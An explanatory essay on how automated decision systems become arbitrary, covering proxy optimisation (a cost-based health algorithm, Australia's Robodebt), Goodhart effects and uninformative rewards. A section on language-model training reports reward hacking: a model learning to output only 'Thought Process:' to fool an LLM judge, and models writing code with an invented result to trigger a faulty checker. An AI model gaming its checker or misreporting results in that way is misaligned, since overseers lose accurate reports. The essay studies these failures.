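# How automated decision systems come to issue meaningless outputs, and how the fault is diagnosed

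## What makes an automated decision arbitrary

An automated decision system is a computer program that uses recorded facts to produce a verdict or an instruction, such as granting a loan, rejecting an applicant or sending an ambulance to an address. Governments, hospitals and companies use these programs partly because they apply the same procedure to every case, which officials may not. But a program can keep issuing decisions in the usual format and on schedule after they have stopped depending on the facts that should determine them. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists all call roughly this kind of output "arbitrary", though they mean somewhat different things by the word.

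### A mobile clinic and ten districts

Suppose a health service has one mobile clinic for ten districts. Each morning a program picks the district where the clinic will spend the day. It should pick the district with the greatest need for care. That is the decision's *target*, the thing it should achieve or get right.

The *present state* is the actual situation in the ten districts that morning, including who is ill, which surgeries have closed, and where the flu has arrived. The program gets information about it only through a *recorded input*, such as a spreadsheet in which clerks enter the cases nurses report and the calls to the clinic's booking line. The *age of data* is the time since somebody last observed the facts behind an entry.

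Nobody can count need directly, so the spreadsheet has no column for it. The designers instead pick a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. Calls to the booking line are an obvious choice, and a reasonable one as long as ill people call.

The program then needs a rule for choosing a destination from the spreadsheet. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* distinguishes programs that carry out rules written by people from programs that learn a rule, either by imitating past human decisions or by predicting an outcome. The health service could write the rule by hand, such as going where the call count is highest. Or it could let the program learn from a *reward*, a score that a learning system uses to determine which outputs to repeat. Each evening, a supervisor might score the usefulness of that day's visit from 0 to 10, and the program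 would adjust its rule to favour choices that scored highly.

Learning usually involves chance as well. The *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator. It determines, for example, the program's initial settings and the order in which it works through past mornings. Some programs also draw random numbers every morning, for instance to break ties.

*Drift* is a change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and target, since the designers built the system. For example, if the young families of district 6 switch to a booking app, they stop calling even though their children are as ill as before.

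The path from world to decision therefore runs as follows:

present state → recorded input → rule → decision

Four faults can break the link between need and the program's decision. The program's rule may optimise a proxy that no longer tracks need. Training may have lacked an informative reward, so that the rule never had much to do with need. The program's data may be outdated because the world has changed. Or the choice may depend on chance during training, so that a different random seed would have sent the clinic elsewhere.

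### The dependence criterion

An output is arbitrary when it does not depend on the present facts that ought to govern it. The test is whether the decision, or at least the odds of each possible decision, would change if the system stayed the same but the present facts differed in a way that matters to the target. For example, a mobile clinic's destination today is arbitrary if it would have been the same had flu broken out in district 7 overnight, or had need changed in any other way. This is true even if the clinic happens to go where the sick people are.

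American administrative law has a closely similar test. Pierce writes in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026) that courts have required reasoned decisions from government agencies for over a century, and that the Supreme Court demanded a "rational connection between the facts found and the choice made" in *State Farm* (1983). Under an earlier Supreme Court opinion, reproduced by Justia, a court may not substitute its own judgment for the agency's, so an agency can pass with a decision that the judges think is mistaken. The legal test differs from the dependence criterion in that it concerns the explanation an agency gives, and an agency can write a good explanation for a decision it would have made whatever the facts were.

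Courts can also find a decision arbitrary when it still depends partly on the facts. ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans* describes a class action over Medicaid assistance for adults with developmental disabilities. A federal judge held that the state's health department, which had used a formula to predict what each person would need, "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights". According to the ACLU, whose lawyers represented the plaintiffs, officials had to throw out two-thirds of the historical records because of entry errors and data that made no sense, and the state's own testing found differences between regions that nobody could explain. This is one side's account, and the formula presumably still responded to some facts about each person. ACLU of Idaho's *K.W. v. Armstrong* reports that the case settled in 2016,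 that the state has not produced a fair replacement since, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed things up.

### Measuring dependence

Information theory turns the criterion into a number. Write S for the present state and D for the decision. The entropy H(D) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about the decision; a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. H(D|S) is the uncertainty that remains once the observer learns the present state. The difference between them is the mutual information:

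I(S;D) = H(D) − H(D|S)

An output is arbitrary, in the strict sense, when the mutual information I(S;D) is zero. For a learning agent, *Reinforcement Learning with Simple Sequence Priors* (2023) describes this quantity as how much the state reveals about the action the agent will select. It is never negative, and it is zero when state and action are independent (*A space of goals*, 2021).

Suppose that each morning exactly one district has the greatest need, that all ten are equally likely to be that district, and that nothing else matters. The largest possible value of I(S;D) is then log₂ 10, about 3.32 bits. Five ways of dispatching the clinic give these figures:

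| Dispatch rule | H(D) | H(D\|S) | I(S;D) | Mornings in the neediest district |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the neediest district | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | 100% |
| The neediest on half of mornings, otherwise one of the other nine at random | 3.32 | 2.58 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Always district 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| A lottery among the ten | 3.32 | 3.32 | 0 | 10% |
| Always the next district after the neediest (1 follows 10) | 3.32 | 0 | 3.32 | 0% |

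The lottery and the clinic that never leaves district 4 both score zero, although they look very different. Under the lottery, the clinic goes somewhere new most mornings, and an observer could easily mistake this for responsiveness.

Zero dependence is rightly called "arbitrary" because today's facts then give no reason for today's output. If a year of destinations were shuffled among the mornings, the clinic would do just as much good on average. Zero dependence also limits how well the system can do. If D is independent of S, the expected benefit is an average over fixed destinations, weighted by how often the program picks each, and an average can't exceed its largest member. Sending the clinic to the best single district every day would therefore do at least as well as the program.

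Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved a general result of this type for devices that control physical systems. They measured success by how far a controller reduces the entropy of the system, that is, the uncertainty about where the system will end up. A controller that acts without observing the state can achieve some reduction, ΔH_open. A controller that does observe the state can achieve at most

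ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

where X is the system's state and C the controller's. Their simplest case is a system that is either 0 or 1, with a controller that can leave it alone or flip it. Acting blind, the controller cannot reduce the uncertainty at all. If it first observes the value, it can remove all of it. When I(X;C) is zero, the bound collapses to what blind control achieves. They also showed that a blind controller gains nothing by mixing its actions at random, since some single fixed action always does as well. Knowing the averages does not rescue it either: *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* makes the point that a controller relying only on the statistics of the state cannot reliably determine which action the actual state calls for. The health service may know that district 4 has the worst year overall and still have no idea where to go on Tuesday.

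### Why dependence alone does not make a decision good

The bound is only an upper limit, and a system can waste all the information it has. If the clinic always drives to the district after the neediest one, its destination carries the full 3.32 bits about need, but it never treats the people who need it most. Mutual information measures only how closely the decision varies with the facts, so a high value doesn't mean the decision is right.

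A decision can also depend on a relevant trait indirectly, through a feature that happens to correlate with it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes a coach who picks runners by the colour of their sneakers. This is normally arbitrary, however consistently the coach does it. But suppose the only supplier makes small sneakers red and large ones blue, and runners with bigger feet are faster. Then colour helps predict speed, and the coach's choices carry information about speed until the supplier changes its range.

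The criterion also leaves open how much dependence is enough. The same chapter gives a typical AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 for deployed risk models. The AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so random guessing scores 0.5. Child protection agencies use such models to screen reports of abuse. Everyone would call a random screening tool illegitimate, but the chapter doesn't specify how accurate a tool would have to be to be acceptable.

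Three technical cautions apply to the zero. First, S has to be the whole relevant state, because testing one fact at a time can miss a real connection. *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics* (2025) notes that an action can be independent of each of two variables and still be informative about the pair. Suppose the van carries either children's or adults' medicines, depending on what the depot has, and one group is ill in district 1 and the other in district 2. A program that always sends the van to the group its medicines suit is doing its job perfectly. Yet if separate coin tosses decide the load and which group is ill in which district, the destination is independent of each of those facts alone.

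Second, the facts have to vary. If district 4 had the greatest need every morning of the year, even a perfect dispatcher would score zero bits. We could not tell from that year's logs what the program would do if the greatest need moved to another district.

Third, later steps cannot recover information lost earlier on the path. By the data processing inequality, I(S;D) cannot exceed the mutual information between the present state and the recorded input, provided the program has no other source of information about that state. If the spreadsheet is so old that it is unrelated to conditions this morning, a better rule will not make the decision any less arbitrary.

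### Three senses of the word, and four causes

The philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman examine what people mean when they call algorithms arbitrary. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness of Machine Learning Code* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) summarises the three senses they identify as "unpredictable", "unconstrained" and "unreasonable". An unpredictable decision is one that people cannot foresee and plan around. An unconstrained decision is not bound by any rule or standard set in advance. An unreasonable decision fails to serve the aims of whoever makes it, and Creel and Hellman think the complaint is usually about this kind of decision.

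They also think the complaint has less moral force than it seems to, because a lender who uses a bad screening tool mostly harms itself. The serious wrong, in their view, begins when many lenders use the same tool and shut the same people out everywhere. The textbook chapter is stricter. It argues that when the stakes are high, decision makers owe the people affected some justification, even if those people can try elsewhere. A fault can be diagnosed without settling this dispute. For example, a health service that wants to treat the sickest already has reason to care whether its clinic's decisions depend on need.

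An output that doesn't depend on need is unreasonable in Creel and Hellman's sense, whatever fault produced it, unless someone deliberately chose a lottery, as people sometimes do to be fair. Whether the output is arbitrary in the other two senses depends on the cause.

Optimising a proxy makes a decision arbitrary only in the sense that it is unreasonable. A definite rule constrains where the clinic goes, and anyone with the call log can predict the destination, but the rule optimises the wrong quantity.

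Outdated data gives nearly the same profile. The program follows its rule exactly, and a clerk with the old spreadsheet could predict the result. Residents who know about yesterday's outbreak will find the destination baffling, but the rule may be a good one that would work again once the data is updated.

A program can also be trained without an informative reward. Suppose the supervisor is busy and enters a 7 every evening, whatever happened. The program learns nothing about need from these marks. Such training is "reward-free" in the sense that no signal separates good outputs from bad, either because there is no reward or because the reward is on average no higher for good outputs. *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) uses the term in an unrelated sense, for an agent that first explores its environment without a reward and later receives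 one to plan for. The rule that results from the supervisor's 7s will be reasonable only by luck. It may also be unpredictable before training, since the marks do nothing to determine which rule the program ends up with, though the program may repeat its choices consistently once training stops.

Chance is the only cause that can make a decision arbitrary in all three senses. Creel and Hellman doubted that "unconstrained" fits algorithms, because an algorithm is a set of rules and gives the same result on the same input. Cooper and colleagues object that this is true of a finished model but not of the procedure that makes it. Running the training code again on a different subset of the data produces a different model, which gives different verdicts on some of the same people. Some of this variation follows the laws of probability, but some may not. To run faster, PyTorch, a popular software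 library for machine learning, makes choices about how to execute code while the code is running, and these can alter the result in ways that probability theory is not guaranteed to describe. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (Cooper, 2024) connects this kind of variation with legal ideas of arbitrariness and due process.

The objection seems right but incomplete. If two versions of the dispatch program are equally accurate over the year, and on 3 March one picks district 2 and the other district 9, no rule the health service adopted explains the difference. Researchers call such disagreements multiplicity, and *Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025), a systematic review of the field, locates the arbitrariness in the selection of a model during development. It is less clear how far the arbitrariness reaches the people the decisions affect. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*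 (2026), a field experiment in college admissions, notes that the literature has had little evidence on whether arbitrariness between models makes the decisions of deployed systems arbitrary.

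## Optimising a proxy for the goal

A program that optimises a proxy may send help to the wrong people even if it has no bugs, reads up-to-date data and predicts the proxy accurately. Perhaps the best-known case comes from American health care.

### A health algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care-management programmes, which give extra attention to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so they buy algorithms to pick the patients. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used one. Outside researchers usually have to study such products without seeing how they work, but this team had the algorithm's inputs, scores and objective, along with the patients' medical records. According to Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, the sample contained 6,079 patients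 who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White.

According to *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025), lecture slides that reproduce pages of the study, the algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs for the following year. The data included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified a patient for the programme. A score above the 55th sent the patient's name to their doctor, who considered whether the programme would help.

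The algorithm predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. They had more severe diabetes, higher blood pressure and more kidney failure, and among patients the algorithm classed as very high-risk, they had 26.3% more chronic illnesses, as Scientific American reports.

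This happens because patients do not all get the care they need. The health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the sample had insurance, but the researchers point to other obstacles, such as transport, jobs and child care, and to distrust between patients and doctors. An accurate forecast of spending reproduces the resulting gap in spending. To measure the effect, the researchers simulated a fairer selection, replacing healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the marginal patients on both sides were equally ill. At the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

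The scores still rose with illness, so they were not arbitrary in the strict sense of being unrelated to it. But two equally ill people could get different scores because the health system had spent less on one of them in the past.

New York's financial regulator and its health commissioner wrote to UnitedHealth Group on 25 October 2019. In the letter, quoted in Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they demanded that the company either show that the Impact Pro algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, they objected specifically to using historic spending to triage current patients. NIHCM, an American health-care research foundation, notes that the bias falls significantly when the model takes account of health status as well as spending.

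Training labels can also introduce a proxy. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging Facts, Judging Norms*, asked some people factual questions about pictures and texts, such as whether a dog looks aggressive, and asked others whether the same item broke a rule, such as a ban on aggressive dogs. The factual answers implied more violations than people found when they judged the rule directly. A model trained on the factual labels and used to enforce the rule is therefore harsher than the people whose judgment it is supposed to reproduce. Someone who reads "aggressive: yes" in a spreadsheet could easily mistake the annotator's description of the dog for a judgment that the rule was broken.

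### What selection does to an imperfect score

As a proxy, cost was wrong in a particular direction for a particular group. A proxy misleads anyone who selects on it even when its errors favour no one, and the size of the resulting error can be calculated with simple algebra.

Let V be the true value of an option, such as how far a district's need for the mobile clinic is above or below average. Let the proxy be U = V + E, where E is an error. Suppose V and E are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. If a district scores u, how much need should the health service expect there?

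Write b = var(V) / (var(V) + var(E)) and split V into two parts, V = bU + R. The covariance of R with U is

cov(V,U) − b·var(U) = var(V) − var(V) = 0

because U contains V once and the error is independent of V. R and U are jointly normal, so zero covariance makes them independent, and R averages zero whatever the score. Hence

expected V given U = u is u · var(V) / (var(V) + var(E))

With equal variances, the fraction is one half. A district that scores 4 points above the mean has, on average, 2 points of extra need and 2 points of error. This holds even though the error averages zero over all districts, because selecting high scores tends to select districts with positive errors.

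Suppose the health service has many districts and visits the 1% with the highest scores, and that V and E each have a standard deviation of 1. The chosen districts score 3.77 on average, and their true need averages 1.88. If the health service could see need directly, the top 1% would average 2.67. The average score is therefore twice the average need, but the health service still gets about 71% of the achievable benefit. That percentage is the correlation between U and V, and in this normal model it is the same at any cut-off. Stricter selection also keeps raising the average need of the chosen districts, because the expected need of a district with score u is u/2.

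This is a fairly comforting result. An honest but noisy proxy leads to disappointment, and the decision remains much better than a lottery.

### When the errors have heavy tails

This reassurance depends on the errors following a normal distribution, under which extreme errors are very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Financial returns, for example, are heavy-tailed.

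An option's score is the sum of its true value V and an error E. If V and E are independent and both standard normal, a score of 10 most likely comes from 5 of each, because two fairly unusual values are more probable than one extreme value. If V stays normal but the density of large errors falls only with the fourth power of their size, nearly all options with a score of 10 combine an ordinary V with a huge error. This is because a V of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than a V of 0, while an error of 10 is only 16 times rarer than an error of 5. For large scores, the expected V is then roughly 4 divided by the score, which is 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.2 at a score of 20, so beyond some point selecting for higher scores lowers the expected true value. With standard normal errors, the expected V at those scores would be 5 and 10.

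Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove the general version. Suppose V and E are independent, V has a finite mean, and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than V's. Then, as the threshold t rises,

expected V given U ≥ t → expected V

According to Goodhart's law, a measure ceases to be a good measure when it becomes a target. A system may select outputs by a proxy score, which equals their true value V plus an error. If the error's tail is heavy enough, selecting for ever higher scores does no better, in the limit, than picking at random. If the tail is light enough and V has no upper bound, the expected V instead grows without limit.

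To train a language model on human feedback, developers first train a *reward model* to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. The reward model is a proxy for those preferences and makes mistakes, so developers usually add a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. They hope that keeping the model close to the original will stop it from exploiting the reward model's worst errors. Kwa and colleagues show that this fails if the errors are heavy-tailed. A model can then produce a vastly overrated answer on rare occasions and behave normally otherwise. Its average reward can be arbitrarily high while its KL divergence is close to zero and its true value is no better than before training.

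Nobody can observe a real reward model's errors directly, so the researchers looked at its rewards, which would normally have heavy tails if the errors did. They tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. The small model's rewards for random text were approximately normal, as were Starling's for 16,000 texts that a chat model had written. Starling's rewards for 30,000 random strings were ambiguous, with an outlier in one plot that could indicate a heavy tail. A search for strings with extreme rewards found only strings with modest rewards, which the chat model would almost never have written. The evidence points to light tails, but two models from 2024 are a small sample and the search covered a tiny part of the possible texts.

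The reassuring theorem requires errors to be independent of value as well as light-tailed, and the researchers say that independence seems to fail in practice. In an earlier experiment they cite, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*) used a large reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller ones to imitate it, and optimised against the smaller ones. The large model's score rose at first and then fell as optimisation went on. If reward models have light-tailed errors, dependence between error and value is a natural explanation for the fall.

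Optimising a proxy can favour mediocre answers when the proxy's error depends on the quality of the answer. Suppose the proxy scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes large, normally distributed errors on mediocre ones. It is unbiased at every level of quality, and its errors have no heavy tail. Yet nearly all the top scores go to mediocre answers, because only their scores can exceed their true quality.

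### Reward errors that a model learns to trigger

A worse kind of dependence arises when the system being trained can reliably produce the error. Many developers now train language models by *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. The model writes several answers to a question, a checker marks each as right or wrong, and training makes the approved answers more likely. The checker may be a few lines of code that compare the answer with a key, or another language model.

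*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a failed training run of this kind. The researchers trained a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the model's response. During training the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). When the researchers gave the trained model 5,000 new questions, its entire response was "Thought Process:" in 94.26% of cases, and most of the rest were similar openers, such as a promise to solve the problem step by step. The judge marked about 90% of these responses correct. Judges often give empty answers good marks, and training had led the model to an opener that worked on almost every question.

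A model like this one almost fully meets the dependence criterion for arbitrariness, because it gives the same response whatever the question. Judged by reward alone, its training would have looked very successful.

This was a single run, and it doesn't show which errors are dangerous. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied that question under controlled conditions in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract decimal numbers, for which a perfect checker exists, and they deliberately inserted faults into the checker. Qwen3-1.7B-Base answered 20.6% of problems correctly before training and 85.6% after training with the perfect checker. In a separate run, the checker also approved any answer that contained the word "python", and the trained model got 0.6% right. When the word was "Certainly", it got 64.3% right.

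One word did much more harm than another because rewarding a word also changed the kind of answer the model gave. Rewarding "Certainly" produced a polite opening followed by mostly correct arithmetic, while rewarding "python" produced what looked like a computer program, followed by an invented output. On one problem with the answer 79.637, the model wrote code and reported −33.054 as the result without running it.

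The researchers express the difference with a quantity they call conditional advantage. For each answer y, let A*(y) be how much better it does than the model's other answers to the same question when a perfect checker marks them. For a trigger t, average this over the set S_t of answers that contain the trigger:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y), summed over the answers y in S_t

If C(t) is positive, answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest. The researchers trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word phrases. These four illustrate the pattern:

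| Phrase that the checker rewarded | Frequency before training | C(t) | Share correct after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

A phrase that tends to appear in good answers spreads until nearly every answer passes. Training then stalls because it relies on comparing answers to the same question, and nearly all of them have the same mark. If a common phrase tends to appear in bad answers, training teaches the model to give wrong answers. With the phrase "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions over and over. A rarer phrase that tends to appear in bad answers may do no harm, since correct answers are rewarded first and displace it.

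The checker's error rate at the start is a poor predictor of how much harm its errors will do. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers slightly above or below the right one. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing near misses on one side only. The second checker made fewer mistakes at the start, but the models trained on it did worse, apparently because they learned to systematically overestimate or underestimate. Random errors do much less harm. Models trained on a checker that approved half of all wrong answers at random still scored 82.2%.

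The damage also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been through instruction training, never wrote "python", so the fault that ruined the base model had no effect on it. Even for the base models, the fault did little harm when the checker rewarded the word only half of the time. Using the perfect checker on one training step in ten mostly fixed the stalled runs, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on one step in two.

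Addition is a toy problem, and the researchers planted the faults themselves. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies, many of them with checkers that developers use in practice, and reaches a similar conclusion: whether a model can find and reproduce a checker's error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one study, incomplete tests for computer programs let wrong programs through, which inflated the training reward but did not affect accuracy on new problems. In another, a weak judge awarded points for medical answers, and the share of newly credited points that were wrong grew from 39% to 65% during training because the model was optimising the judge's score. The evidence is narrow, though. Of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and several of the central results come from a single run.

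### Robodebt and a proxy for an input

In the examples so far, the proxy replaced the target. A proxy can also replace a fact that a rule needs, and then even a correct rule gives wrong answers.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The law based a person's entitlement on their income in each fortnight, which claimants had to report. The government also had annual income figures from the tax office. When these did not match the reported income, and the person did not supply evidence such as payslips to explain the difference, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

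For example, a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December, A$26,000 in total, and then loses her job. From January to June she has no income, correctly reports none, and claims benefits. The system spreads the A$26,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, which gives A$1,000 a fortnight. It compares this with the zeros she reported and finds A$13,000 of income that she seems to have hidden. If an income of A$1,000 a fortnight reduced her benefit by, say, A$300, she would receive a demand for A$3,900 that she did not owe.

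The errors from averaging cancel out over the year. The average understates her income by A$1,000 in each of the first 13 fortnights and overstates it by A$1,000 in each of the last 13. But people claim benefits in the fortnights when they earn least, which are the fortnights when the average is too high. The scheme existed to check benefit payments, so it necessarily selected those fortnights. As with the districts that scored well by luck, an error with a mean of zero becomes harmful once something selects the cases where it is positive.

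The averaged figure also did not depend on when a person earned the income, although the law made that timing decisive. Dividing annual income by 26 gave two people with the same total the same figure, whether they had earned it steadily or all at once.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence, concluded in July 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal. It established the fault largely from the government's own documents and officials' testimony, and did not need to audit any sophisticated software. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not permit debts based on averaged income. The government conceded this in a Federal Court case in November 2019. Officials could have found much the same problem at the start by running the calculation for a seasonal worker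 who had reported their income honestly.

### When a proxy is good enough

It can still be reasonable to use a proxy. Human officials rely on them too, and a health service that refused to act on anything but need itself would never send out its mobile clinic. The problem is to decide what conditions a proxy must meet before someone relies on it.

Most importantly, someone needs to have compared the system's output with a better measurement of the target, at least on a sample, and separately for the groups the system might treat differently. The health algorithm had passed a test against cost, which was the wrong measure. Comparing its output with blood pressure readings and counts of chronic illness exposed the problem.

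Such comparisons are difficult. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) explains why the label in a dataset can differ from the outcome people care about. The record may measure the outcome poorly, or the decision itself may change what is recorded. For example, a treatment programme may raise a patient's costs while improving their health, so an evaluation by cost would count some of its successes as failures. The data also show only what happened under the chosen action, not what would have happened under another. A fair comparison therefore needs cases in which the proxy did not determine the treatment.

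The comparison should also cover the cases that the system will select. A proxy can correlate well with the target across the whole population but poorly among the top scorers, as happens with heavy-tailed errors. If the health service plans to visit the top 1% of districts, it should send nurses to check some of those districts rather than rely on an average over all districts.

The risk also depends on who can move the proxy without moving the target. Residents of one district could each ring the booking line twice, but they have little reason to. A language model in training tries a vast number of answers and keeps whatever scores well, so its checker has to meet a much higher standard than one that only grades finished work. A checker's accuracy gives some indication of whether it is good enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which judges with an accuracy of 81% or less left the trained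 model worse than it was at the start, while judges with 92% or more improved it. But they also cite a much more accurate checker that improved the result by only 0.8 points, and the "python" experiments show that a single fault the model can reach may outweigh everything the checker gets right. It is safer to keep measuring the proxy against a trusted check throughout training.

How accurate a proxy needs to be depends on the alternative and on how much harm a mistake does. In the normal model, a proxy with a correlation of 0.7 captures 70% of the possible benefit. That is plenty for dispatching a clinic that would otherwise go to a district at random, because a mistaken trip wastes a day. It is far too weak a basis for demanding money from people who may owe nothing, particularly when an employer or a payslip could supply the true figure.

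Some critics think this case-by-case approach is too generous. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) examine eight consequential systems that predict people's futures and use the predictions to make decisions about them. They argue that all eight share the same flaws, including a mismatch between the predicted quantity and the real goal, and that redesign does not easily remove these flaws. They therefore want developers to have to show that a system is not harmful before anyone deploys it. This seems right for decisions like those made under Robodebt, which instead left people to prove with old payslips that the average was wrong.

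## Training without an informative reward

A program that optimises a proxy has a signal to respond to, but the supervisor who gives the mobile clinic a 7 every evening provides none. Many learning rules still adjust the program rather than leave its choices as they were at the start, and it can become almost certain of a choice for which it has no evidence.

### How a constant reward creates a favourite

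Say the program chooses between two districts and picks district 1 with probability p. It stores a score for each district. The difference between the scores is the log-odds, ln(p/(1−p)), which is zero when both districts are equally likely. A common type of learning rule, the policy gradient, raises the score of the action the program has just taken, in proportion to the reward r and a step size η, and lowers the other score by the same amount. The log-odds therefore change by

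+2ηr(1−p) after a visit to district 1, and

−2ηrp after a visit to district 2.

The average change is p · 2ηr(1−p) − (1−p) · 2ηrp = 0, so the reward does not push the program toward either district on average. But the variance of the change is 4η²r²p(1−p), which is positive as long as both choices remain possible. Each visit therefore shifts the program toward one district or the other, which changes the odds for the next visit.

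Here are five mornings with r = 7 and η = 1/14, so that 2ηr = 1:

| Morning | District drawn | Change in log-odds | Log-odds afterwards | p afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 0 | 50.0% |
| 1 | 1 | +0.50 | 0.50 | 62.2% |
| 2 | 1 | +0.38 | 0.88 | 70.6% |
| 3 | 1 | +0.29 | 1.17 | 76.3% |
| 4 | 2 | −0.76 | 0.41 | 60.1% |
| 5 | 1 | +0.40 | 0.81 | 69.2% |

After three mornings the program favours district 1 by more than three to one, although the supervisor's mark was the same each time. The steps in the table are large so that the effect is easy to see. With ηr = 0.1, the program takes about 1,300 mornings on average to reach the point where it picks one district 95% of the time, and the two districts are equally likely to become the favourite.

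The program then tends to stay there, because the variance shrinks as p approaches 0 or 1. At p = 99%, another visit to district 1 adds only 0.01 to the log-odds when 2ηr = 1. The program can still move back, because the log-odds have no drift. Once it has reached 95%, it has roughly a 64% chance of reaching 99% before it returns to even odds.

The outcome also depends on the learning rule. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) calculate that random rewards lower the expected entropy of a two-action policy when p is between 17.6% and 82.4%, and raise it outside that range. Nearly the same limits hold for the rule above. But their rule makes larger adjustments for rarer actions, so its steps grow instead of shrinking as the policy nears certainty, which tends to keep the policy from settling permanently on one action.

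### Skinner's pigeons

The psychologist B. F. Skinner described a similar effect in *"Superstition" in the Pigeon* (1948). He put hungry pigeons in a cage where a hopper offered food every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed a distinct habit. One kept turning anticlockwise, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage. Skinner argued that each bird happened to be doing something when the food arrived, did it more often afterwards, and was therefore more likely to be doing it when food next arrived.

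Skinner's account is close to the two-district calculation, but it may be wrong about pigeons. John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag repeated the experiment and recorded what the birds did throughout the interval between feedings. *The "Superstition" Experiment* (1971) reported that habits varied between birds mainly early in the interval. Towards the end, when food was due, the birds mostly pecked. Skinner's account requires that they had been pecking when food first arrived, but usually they had not. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that the expectation of food brings out behaviour that pigeons already have.

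The two accounts suggest different outcomes for any learner trained without an informative reward. Repeating the training should produce different habits if accidents decide the result, but similar learners should develop the same habits if existing tendencies decide it.

### Random errors and the factor J

Most rewards carry some information along with their errors. Suppose a checker marks answers as right or wrong. Its false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers it approves, and its false-negative rate is the share of right answers it rejects. A right answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − false-negative rate, and a wrong answer with probability equal to the false-positive rate. The difference between these is

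J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

If a checker approves 80% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, J is 0.5, and the average advantage of a right answer is half what it would be with a perfect checker. Gupta and Joshi explain that training methods which compare each answer with the average for its group cancel the part of the reward that right and wrong answers share. What remains is the correct signal multiplied by J, provided the errors are random. An analysis by Rad and colleagues (2026), which they summarise, predicts the following:

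| Checker | False positives | False negatives | J | Predicted effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 0 | 1 | Learning at full speed |
| Approves half of wrong answers | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | Learning at half speed |
| Reverses 40% of verdicts | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | Learning at a fifth of full speed |
| Tosses a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | Aimless drift |
| Reverses every verdict | 1 | 1 | −1 | Collapse |

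A checker that approves everything also has a J of zero. It has no effect under a training method that compares each answer's score with the group average, because every score equals that average. The supervisor's 7s would be harmless under such a method for the same reason.

Training can tolerate a lot of noise as long as J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report that Lv and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. With clean rewards it reached 75.85%. When the rewards for 50% of the questions were reversed, which makes J zero, the model learned nothing.

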